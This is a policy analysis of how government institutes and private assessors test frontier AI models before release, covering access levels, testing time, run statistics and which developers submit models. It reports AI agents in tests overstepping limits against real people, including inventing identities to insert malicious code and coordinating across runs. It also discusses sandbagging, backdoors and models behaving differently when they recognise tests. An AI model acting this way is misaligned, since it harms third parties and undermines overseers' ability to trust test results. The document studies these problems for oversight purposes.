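| US agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 (texts unpublished) | No legal duty known | None known | No; improvements are voluntary | None known | None known |
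| Executive Order 14409, section 3 (text public) | No; up to 30 days if the developer chooses | No | No | No | No |
| Framework under the order, August 2026 (text unpublished) | No; participation is voluntary | None known; staff use may be limited during review | None known | None known | No; even participation can stay secret |
| British memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 (texts public) | No legal duty | No | No | No | No |
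| White House Accord, September 2026 (text public) | Not to the government; the company hires an auditor | No | Promised, under the supervision of its own board | Only inside the company | No |

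## What government testers can see in a frontier model, and what they cannot

Because the agreements guarantee so little, each developer largely decides how much access an institute gets, from the chat window that customers use to the code, data and staff behind the model. The level of access matters most when a test finds nothing, because either the model is safe or the testers had too little access to find a problem.

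*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its output. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model. The paper relies on public documents, so companies may privately allow more access than it records.

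### From the chat window to the staff

Suppose a tester asks a new model to break into a simulated company network, and the model fails. It might lack the skill, but there are other explanations, and different kinds of access help rule them out.

The shallowest access is to the finished product. The tester types requests as a customer would and learns what an ordinary user can get from the model. When an attempted break-in fails, the tester can't tell whether a filter blocked the request. Usage limits can also prevent a tester from making enough attempts to draw a conclusion. Any institute can test a product that is on sale. In July 2025 the US centre, then called CAISI, did so with ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI first had early access to learn how the system was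 built, then attacked the released version and found two new security weaknesses.

Testers can rule out safeguards as the explanation by using a version of the model without them, which both institutes have had. The developer can supply a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and replies and block the dangerous ones.

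The model might also have deliberately performed below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it may see whether the model tried and failed or didn't try. OpenAI has given several outside organisations direct access to this reasoning, partly so that they could spot sandbagging. It is unclear whether the institutes routinely get the same access. UK AISI's account of its tests in July 2026 describes what an agent "considered" doing next, so its staff evidently read some reasoning, perhaps in summary. Even the full text isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer.

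Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples the tester chooses. A model that fails at network break-ins might succeed after training on a few hundred worked examples, so fine-tuning gives a better idea of the most a skilled user could get it to do. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI has let outsiders do this in the past. There appears to be no public record of an institute fine-tuning a closed frontier model before its release.

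Grey-box access can also include the probabilities a language model gives to every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) before picking one. If the first word of a dangerous answer has a 2% chance, a tester who can read the probabilities sees this in one query, while a tester who can only read answers would need about fifty queries on average to see that word once. The institutes have instead had grey-box access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have given them several versions of classifiers, with details of their design, scores and known weaknesses.

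A tester with full access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can watch the signals inside the model as it works, alter them, and look for skills the model has but isn't using. The developer doesn't have to hand over a copy of the weights, because the tester can work at the company's offices or through a restricted connection. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had tried this kind of white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026. An institute can do it with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2.

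Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. They include the training data, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and logs of which behaviour the training rewarded. If the model in the example breaks into the network by cheating, the logs could show whether training had rewarded cheating. Developers share little of this. The paper finds no company that has given outside evaluators more than an outline of its training data, such as which topics the company left out.

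From interviews with staff, testers would learn about the company itself, such as who monitors its internal agents and what happens when an alarm goes off. Employees also "help you find your blind spots", says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Institute staff presumably discuss their findings with a developer's engineers, but no published agreement gives them a right to interview anyone.

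One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, a model may have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with white-box access could find some backdoors that would be very hard to find through queries, even for someone who had read all the training data.

Developers have reasons to be careful. An evaluator with grey-box access could work out secret details of a model's design, and a leaked list of classifier weaknesses would help criminals. Supervising visitors also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks with temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and they consider grey-box access "clearly within reach". Their argument is convincing for fine-tuning, which OpenAI already sells to customers for some models, but less so for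 white-box access, where a leak would do the company more harm and some of the tools for protecting secrets are still slow and awkward.

### Too few days, and a model that keeps changing

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. The three weeks of access in the earlier example of the late finding contain only 15 business days. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Private testers have had similar limits. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists three cases involving OpenAI models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5.

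Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. These evaluators mostly find obvious problems. A new kind of danger would be easy to miss, because the tests they can run in a week are the ones they wrote for earlier models.

Testers who get a model early are testing a version that the developer is still changing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. Access to both is probably the best arrangement, because testers can develop their tests on the early version and repeat the most important ones on the final version, if the developer leaves a few days between finishing the model and launching it.

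The product can change after launch too. A developer can rewrite the model's standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools. It can also improve the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, which can raise performance considerably without any change to the model. An institute's test results may therefore be out of date within a few months.

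Testing just before launch also comes too late for internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) illustrates this with the Hugging Face hack. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An institute that receives only the model can't check this. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends placing evaluators inside companies continuously in its September 2026 paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They would look at how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended.

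Secrecy limits some testers more than others. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is right. That answer is often classified, so the US centre depends on other agencies for such tests. The developer's engineers may then learn that their model did something dangerous without being allowed to see the output that raised the concern.

### What ten runs can show

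AI agents don't do the same thing every time, so testers have an agent attempt a task repeatedly. Each complete attempt is a run. If the agent has probability p of doing something dangerous in any one run, the chance that it does nothing dangerous in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers therefore see dangerous behavior at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a dangerous behavior occurs in 10% of runs and testers make ten independent runs, their chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They would miss it about a third of the time.

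The same formula gives an upper bound on the true rate after a clean result. Suppose ten runs pass without trouble. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which ten clean runs would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives about 26%, so the testers can say only that the true rate is probably below that. With 122 clean runs, the bound falls to about 2.4%.

| Runs without the danger | 95% upper bound on its rate | Chance of seeing a danger that occurs in 1% of runs |
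| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 122 | 2.4% | 71% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | almost 100% |

Even in the last row, harm is still possible. If customers give a model a million tasks a day and one in a thousand goes wrong, there are a thousand failures a day.

More runs require more computing. If a long run cost $500, a made-up figure, 2,995 runs would cost about $1.5 million, or 15% of the US centre's annual budget, to test one model on one task. The centre could easily afford 30 such runs, but they would leave a bound of 9.5%.

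A danger that testers see is easier to interpret than the absence of one. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent pursues a goal on its own. The model completed the range's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. One success would have been enough to show that the model could complete the attack. Its success rate is much less certain, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate was 30%, a tester with time for only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no success.

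Long tasks also make results sensitive to small changes in a model. If all 32 steps must succeed and each has the same chance of success, a 30% completion rate corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step. Raising the per-step rate to 98% would lift the completion rate to about 52%. A slightly better final version could therefore do much better on the whole task than the checkpoint the testers had.

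### The 122 runs of July 2026

UK AISI got its most worrying result by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. They did 122 runs across seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker could.

On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed the records. They found 19 actions, spread over 10 runs, in which agents had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world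 harm.

The overall rate was 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the models differed widely. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs, about nine runs each. For a single model with nine clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is still about 28%.

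Even these percentages need careful interpretation, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so its results would look more precise than the data justify.

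The conditions were also unusual. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs UK AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed no solution existed within the rules. That may have encouraged it to look for one outside them, although agents also overstepped in runs with the right instructions.

Finding this behavior in a fifth of test runs doesn't show that Mythos 5 does it in a fifth of its work for customers. A bound from clean runs doesn't carry over to customers' use either, and more runs under the same test conditions wouldn't change that. A customer's version has classifiers and usually an easier task, which should lower the rate. But customers also give agents longer jobs with access to real accounts, and some customers are trying to cause harm. Only tests under those conditions could establish how the model behaves in customers' use.

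The episode also showed that UK AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The agents' activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it three days later. UK AISI is now adding monitoring for evaluations in progress. Developers who hesitate to hand over models without safeguards could reasonably cite this case, although OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar incidents in their own testing.

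### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can recognise the test. The 80% accuracy Rost cites for recognising tests is a maximum, not a typical figure, and it depends on the model and the examples used. If half the examples are tests, a model that guesses at random will be right 50% of the time.

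A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and there is some evidence that models do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI that demonstrated how awareness of being tested affects what models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived testers, and Apollo also raised the possibility that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested.

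Suppose a model recognises 80 out of 100 runs as tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere. If all 100 runs are clean, only the other 20 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 3% to about 14%. The testers usually can't tell which 20 those are. Access to the model's reasoning or internals might help them find out, which is one reason to want more than chat access.

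In UK AISI's case, the institute called its evidence "a mixed picture" on whether the agents thought the real people they targeted were part of the exercise. If the agents believed everything was a simulation, they might be more careful in real use, but that belief would not have protected the people they targeted.

### What OpenAI promised four private assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they are to get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and discussions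 with researchers and engineers.

This goes well beyond what OpenAI had offered METR in June. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. They can query checkpoints from the middle of training and see relevant code, datasets, and records of what training rewarded, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it looks bad. It also chooses which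 employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can use the checkpoints and monitoring records. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mostly report to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work.

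Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* mentions access to raw reasoning and to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

The table sets these promises against what the institutes are publicly known to have had. "None known" doesn't rule out private arrangements.

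| Kind of access | British and American institutes | OpenAI's private assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version without safeguards | Yes | METR, in June 2026 |
| Visible reasoning | Some at UK AISI; routine access unconfirmed | METR in June; Transluce from December |
| Fine-tuning | None known for closed models | No explicit promise known |
| Weights and internal signals | Open-weight models only, as far as is known | Goodfire |
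| Checkpoints from during training | Probably, for some models | Apollo and METR |
| Training data and records | None known beyond outlines | Apollo and METR, for agreed runs and questions |
| Source code | None known | Apollo, where relevant |
| Staff interviews | No known right | Apollo and Transluce, with staff whom OpenAI approves |

OpenAI has promised private organisations more insight into its training and internal use of models than any government institute is known to have received from a developer. But the institutes test models from several companies, and governments can give them secret information about weapons that a nonprofit would never see. The private assessors mostly check whether models and safeguards behave as intended, so their work can't replace tests of what a model could help a terrorist or a hacker do.

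Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and decides whom they can talk to. Von Arx points out that no assessor can read Slack, the messaging system employees use to discuss their work. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

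Deeper access also takes more time to use. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face hack in the summer had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often wrong or overconfident. Four months should be long enough to avoid that problem for Apollo's narrow questions, but an institute that received the same records a week before a launch could do little with them.

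The choice of questions may limit the four assessments more than the access does. As thezvi notes, none of them is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can study an internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the announced terms don't mention sending them to a government institute.

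## Which developers submit models, and how access is withheld

An institute can test an unreleased closed model only if the developer submits it. News reports often say that a company takes part in government testing, but that can mean four different things:

- The company has signed an agreement. xAI signed one with the US centre in May 2026, but there appears to be no public record of the centre testing a particular xAI model before launch.
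- It has submitted a particular model. A company with an agreement can submit one model and keep back the next, as Anthropic did with UK AISI in 2026.
- It submitted the model before launch. Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI in 2025, but only after the public could use it.
- It gave testers enough time and access to find problems. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

UK AISI evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, some of them open-source, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Outsiders can't tell from that total how many tests took place before launch, or how many models the institute asked for and didn't get.

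The table gives the public record in early December 2026. "None known" allows for private submissions.

| Developer | Agreement with the US centre | Agreement with UK AISI or the British government | Early access known to the public | Late, missing or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, to UK AISI (September 2026) | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026): unknown. GPT-6.2 Astra: tested by December 2026, perhaps after launch |
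| Anthropic | August 2024, renegotiated by May 2026 | February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024); Mythos and Fable (by June 2026), all to UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026): withheld from UK AISI. Opus 5.5 (September 2026): reportedly withheld, unconfirmed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | December 2025 | Some access for UK AISI by April 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025): shared after release. Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026): UK AISI testing it, start date unknown |
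| Microsoft | May 2026 | 2026 | None known | Unknown |
| xAI | May 2026 | None known | None known | Unknown |
| Meta | None known, though it reportedly accepted the White House framework in August 2026 | None known | None known | Gave UK AISI no early access as of April 2024, according to Politico |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | None known | None known | None known | The US centre tested models from all three after release |

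Officials have sometimes described fuller participation than this. In May 2026 a British minister told the Commons that UK AISI had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. That could mean that UK AISI tested the models or that it met with the companies.

### Late access in 2024 and 2025

At the end of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that governments and leading developers would test new models together before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI anything close to pre-release access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

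Anthropic arranged pre-deployment testing soon afterwards. Jackson reported that Clark later said UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Practical difficulties therefore probably explain Anthropic's slow start better than unwillingness does.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was partly about what counts as a launch. Google made the model publicly available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and declared it generally available in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it made at the Seoul summit, and TIME reported that Google had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

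If the June date counts as the release, Google may have shared the model in time. The March date matters more for safety, because someone who wants help with a cyber-attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. An agreement that promises access "before release" would have to specify which date it means.

### Anthropic's pause in July 2026

A developer can also suspend testing because the tests have become dangerous. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July 2026. A week later, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

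It isn't clear whether "external" included governments. In UK AISI's own incident that month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was still running in the institute's cyber tests at least two days after the halt began, and the institute's staff ended those runs themselves. The halt may have covered only tests by private firms, or it may have taken a few days to take effect at the institute. It is unknown whether the halt affected the US centre.

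### The models UK AISI did not get

Until September 2026, UK AISI seemed to have good access to Anthropic's most capable models. In April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government wrote to business leaders, citing UK AISI's test results. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

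On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received it for testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's claim that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. That claim seems too broad, given what happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* limits the claim to Anthropic's models, but even the narrower version is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 report.

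UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to the institute before release. He added in the letter, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that no organisation outside the United States had the model when Anthropic released it. Anthropic had therefore not singled out the British institute. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month but did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

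Anthropic gave no public reason for refusing Britain access to its new model. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to withhold it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times story. They had grounds for suspicion because in June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards.

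The evidence that Anthropic declined to submit a second model is much weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, identifies that model as Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September. Kelly relied on a Politico report about the White House, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed the claim when the article appeared.

### Washington asks to go first

That Politico report, published on 24 September, said that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

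A senior American official justified the request to Politico by saying that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the developers were "American companies". The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request may therefore have been made before it was reported, which would fit the timing of Mythos 5.1.

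Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, but it is less clear whether OpenAI was. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September, and OpenAI had also submitted the model to the White House's review. The request concerned only the order of testing, so OpenAI could have satisfied both governments if the American review came first.

The order of testing can still decide whether the second tester gets any time. For example, a model might be ready on 1 June and due to launch on 1 July. If American agencies test first and use the full 30 days that the executive order of June 2026 allows, they finish on 30 June and UK AISI has no time left before the launch. The developer could postpone the launch for the British test, but it has no duty to.

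The companies also had a reason to comply with a mere request. They had to choose between disappointing UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's report. Anthropic knew from the export ban in June how damaging that displeasure could be.

De Zoete's letter said UK AISI could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. On this view, the institute doesn't need every model, provided it sees one from each new generation. That is enough for general warnings about what AI can do, but not for finding weak safeguards, because each company builds its own.

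On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech that the government had worked with Washington and the developers so that UK AISI would "retain access" to models before their release. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

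Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request involved OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so his example did not show that either of them had resumed submissions. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* says that Washington had blocked access for testing bodies anywhere outside the US, but ENISA's work on Mythos 5 suggests that the restriction was narrower.

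UK AISI provided better evidence about OpenAI on 1 December, when it published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models completed the institute's hardest simulated cyber-attack without the usual safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI evidently still worked with the institute, though the article does not say whether GPT-6.2 Astra was tested before its launch. There seems to be no comparable public result for Mythos 5.1.

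When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. In September, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had called any British AI strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

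### Testing open-weight models without consent

An institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. It can download the published weights and run the model on its own computers. It can then remove safeguards, retrain the model or study its internal signals for as long as it likes, and the developer may not know. The main limit is hardware. DeepSeek's V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold.

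On 30 September 2025, the US centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with American models on performance, security and censorship. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but less capable than the leading American ones.

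CAISI's mandate includes competition with China, so readers have some reason to be wary when it ranks Chinese models below American ones. But other researchers can check its work on the Chinese models because they can download the same weights. They could not check a test of an unreleased closed model this way.

An institute can test a model without the developer's consent only after release, because until then only the developer has the weights. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V3.1 appeared 40 days after the model's release on 21 August 2025, and by then anyone could have downloaded a copy. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model because it runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers. The institute's findings can still warn users and inform decisions about the next model.

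A developer could give an institute an open-weight model before publishing it. Early testing is arguably most valuable for these models, because mistakes cannot be undone after the weights are published, but the White House framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes them.

### Do the riskiest models stay out?

If developers can choose whether to submit, those with the most to hide may choose not to. A developer compares the benefit of submitting, B, with the cost of delay, D, and the expected cost of a bad finding. That last cost is the chance of a bad finding, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The developer submits when

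B > D + pL.

Here are two imaginary firms that differ only in how likely their models are to have a serious flaw. All the numbers are invented.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit of submitting (B) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost of delay (D) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a bad finding (p) | 5% | 40% |
| Loss from a bad finding (L) | $200 million | $200 million |
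| Total expected cost (D + pL) | $20 million | $90 million |
| Decision | Submits | Stays out |

With these numbers, a firm stays out if its chance of a bad finding is above 10%. An institute that saw only firms like A would find a serious flaw in 5% of models. The average for the two firms is 22.5%, so the institute would think the industry much safer than it is.

The calculation leaves out the cost of a flaw that no tester finds. Suppose such a flaw has a 50% chance of causing a scandal after launch that would cost the firm $600 million, and early testing would prevent the scandal. Submitting then saves firm B another $120 million on average (40% × 50% × $600 million) and firm A another $15 million. Both firms now submit, and firm B, the riskier one, gains $60 million while firm A gains $25 million.

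In general, if q is the chance of a scandal and S is the damage to the firm, the riskier firm has the stronger reason to submit whenever qS is larger than L. The selection argument therefore applies best to harms nobody would trace back to the model, and to flaws the firm already knows about and could fix without the institute's help.

The risk to a company's reputation can discourage it from staying out if customers assume the worst about companies that do. But customers must be able to see who stayed out, and under the White House framework even participation can remain secret. Public pressure has some effect. OpenAI promised private assessors deep access after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the week ITPro reported the agreements, California sued the company over what the state called a loss of control. But this pressure built up after the harm was public, and OpenAI chose the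 assessors.

Developers may also submit models to stay on good terms with federal agencies that buy from them. Anthropic is a partial exception. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement with the US centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It may have wanted to repair relations, or it may have found the tests useful.

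The American sign-up of May 2026 is weaker evidence against the selection argument than it appears. Tom's Hardware writes that every major American frontier lab now takes part, although the five companies it names do not include Meta. Signing a voluntary agreement commits a company to little, because it can decide later which models to submit. The companies may also have hoped to avoid something stricter. A day before the announcement, reports said the administration was considering a mandatory review.

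Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-6 Astra. Both were among the most dangerous models of their time for cyber-attacks, so these two companies did not generally withhold their riskiest models. Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, but it gave the model to comparable American organisations, so fear of a bad finding is an unlikely explanation.

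Politics explains that case better. Suppose submitting to a foreign institute would annoy firm A's own government, at a hypothetical cost to the firm of $25 million. Its total cost would rise from $20 million to $45 million, more than the $30 million benefit in the first calculation, so firm A would stay out even though its model is probably safe. A developer's decision not to submit a model may therefore be better evidence of diplomatic concerns than of danger.

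CAISI's DeepSeek results fit the selection argument better, since DeepSeek had no known testing agreement and far weaker safeguards than developers with agreements. The results don't prove it, because Chinese developers may have invested less in safeguards for other reasons and had no obvious way to submit a model to the US government. A fairer comparison would use developers from the same country. An institute could buy ordinary access to closed models that developers had not submitted for early testing, run the same tests on them soon after launch, and see whether they did worse than the submitted models.

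## Who receives the findings and who can act on them

When an institute finds a serious weakness in a model, someone else has to act on it. The institute can tell the developer, other agencies, ministers or the White House, legislators, institutes abroad, or the public. These recipients have very different powers, and some may hear only a softened version of the finding, or nothing.

### The developer and other agencies

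The developer usually receives the findings first and can do the most about them, but it may choose not to act. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that nobody at the frontier companies or in the federal government is legally required to listen to the US centre.

Developers publish some findings in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, but none credited to the US centre. Because developers write the cards, readers can't tell whether the centre found nothing or the companies left its findings out.

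An institute that wants to publish its own account may have to show the developer the text first. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its text in June 2026, but it isn't publicly known whether the institutes accept similar terms. Such a review does little harm if it only corrects errors and protects trade secrets, but a right to remove conclusions would let the company decide what the public learns about its model.

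Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director decide when to share cyber assessments with developers and researchers, as the letter in Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes. A company could therefore have to wait for an intelligence agency's permission before it learns what to fix.

Other agencies have powers that the institutes lack. A purchasing agency can refuse to buy a model. NIST lists an agreement for the centre to support evaluation during purchasing by the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. Evaluators who join the centre's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce can learn the results early, but what they must do with a finding isn't public. Classification can keep a result from colleagues who lack the right clearance.

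An agency with power may also act without much regard for the institute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, the centre's own parent, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The department fully lifted the order 18 days later. The centre's staff seem to have tested the model shortly before the order, but Transformer concludes that their results had little influence. Instead, presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision.

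UK AISI seems better connected. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025.

### Ministers, legislators and institutes abroad

A minister or president can press a company directly or tell a department to use its powers. They can also tell the institute to keep quiet, since it works for them.

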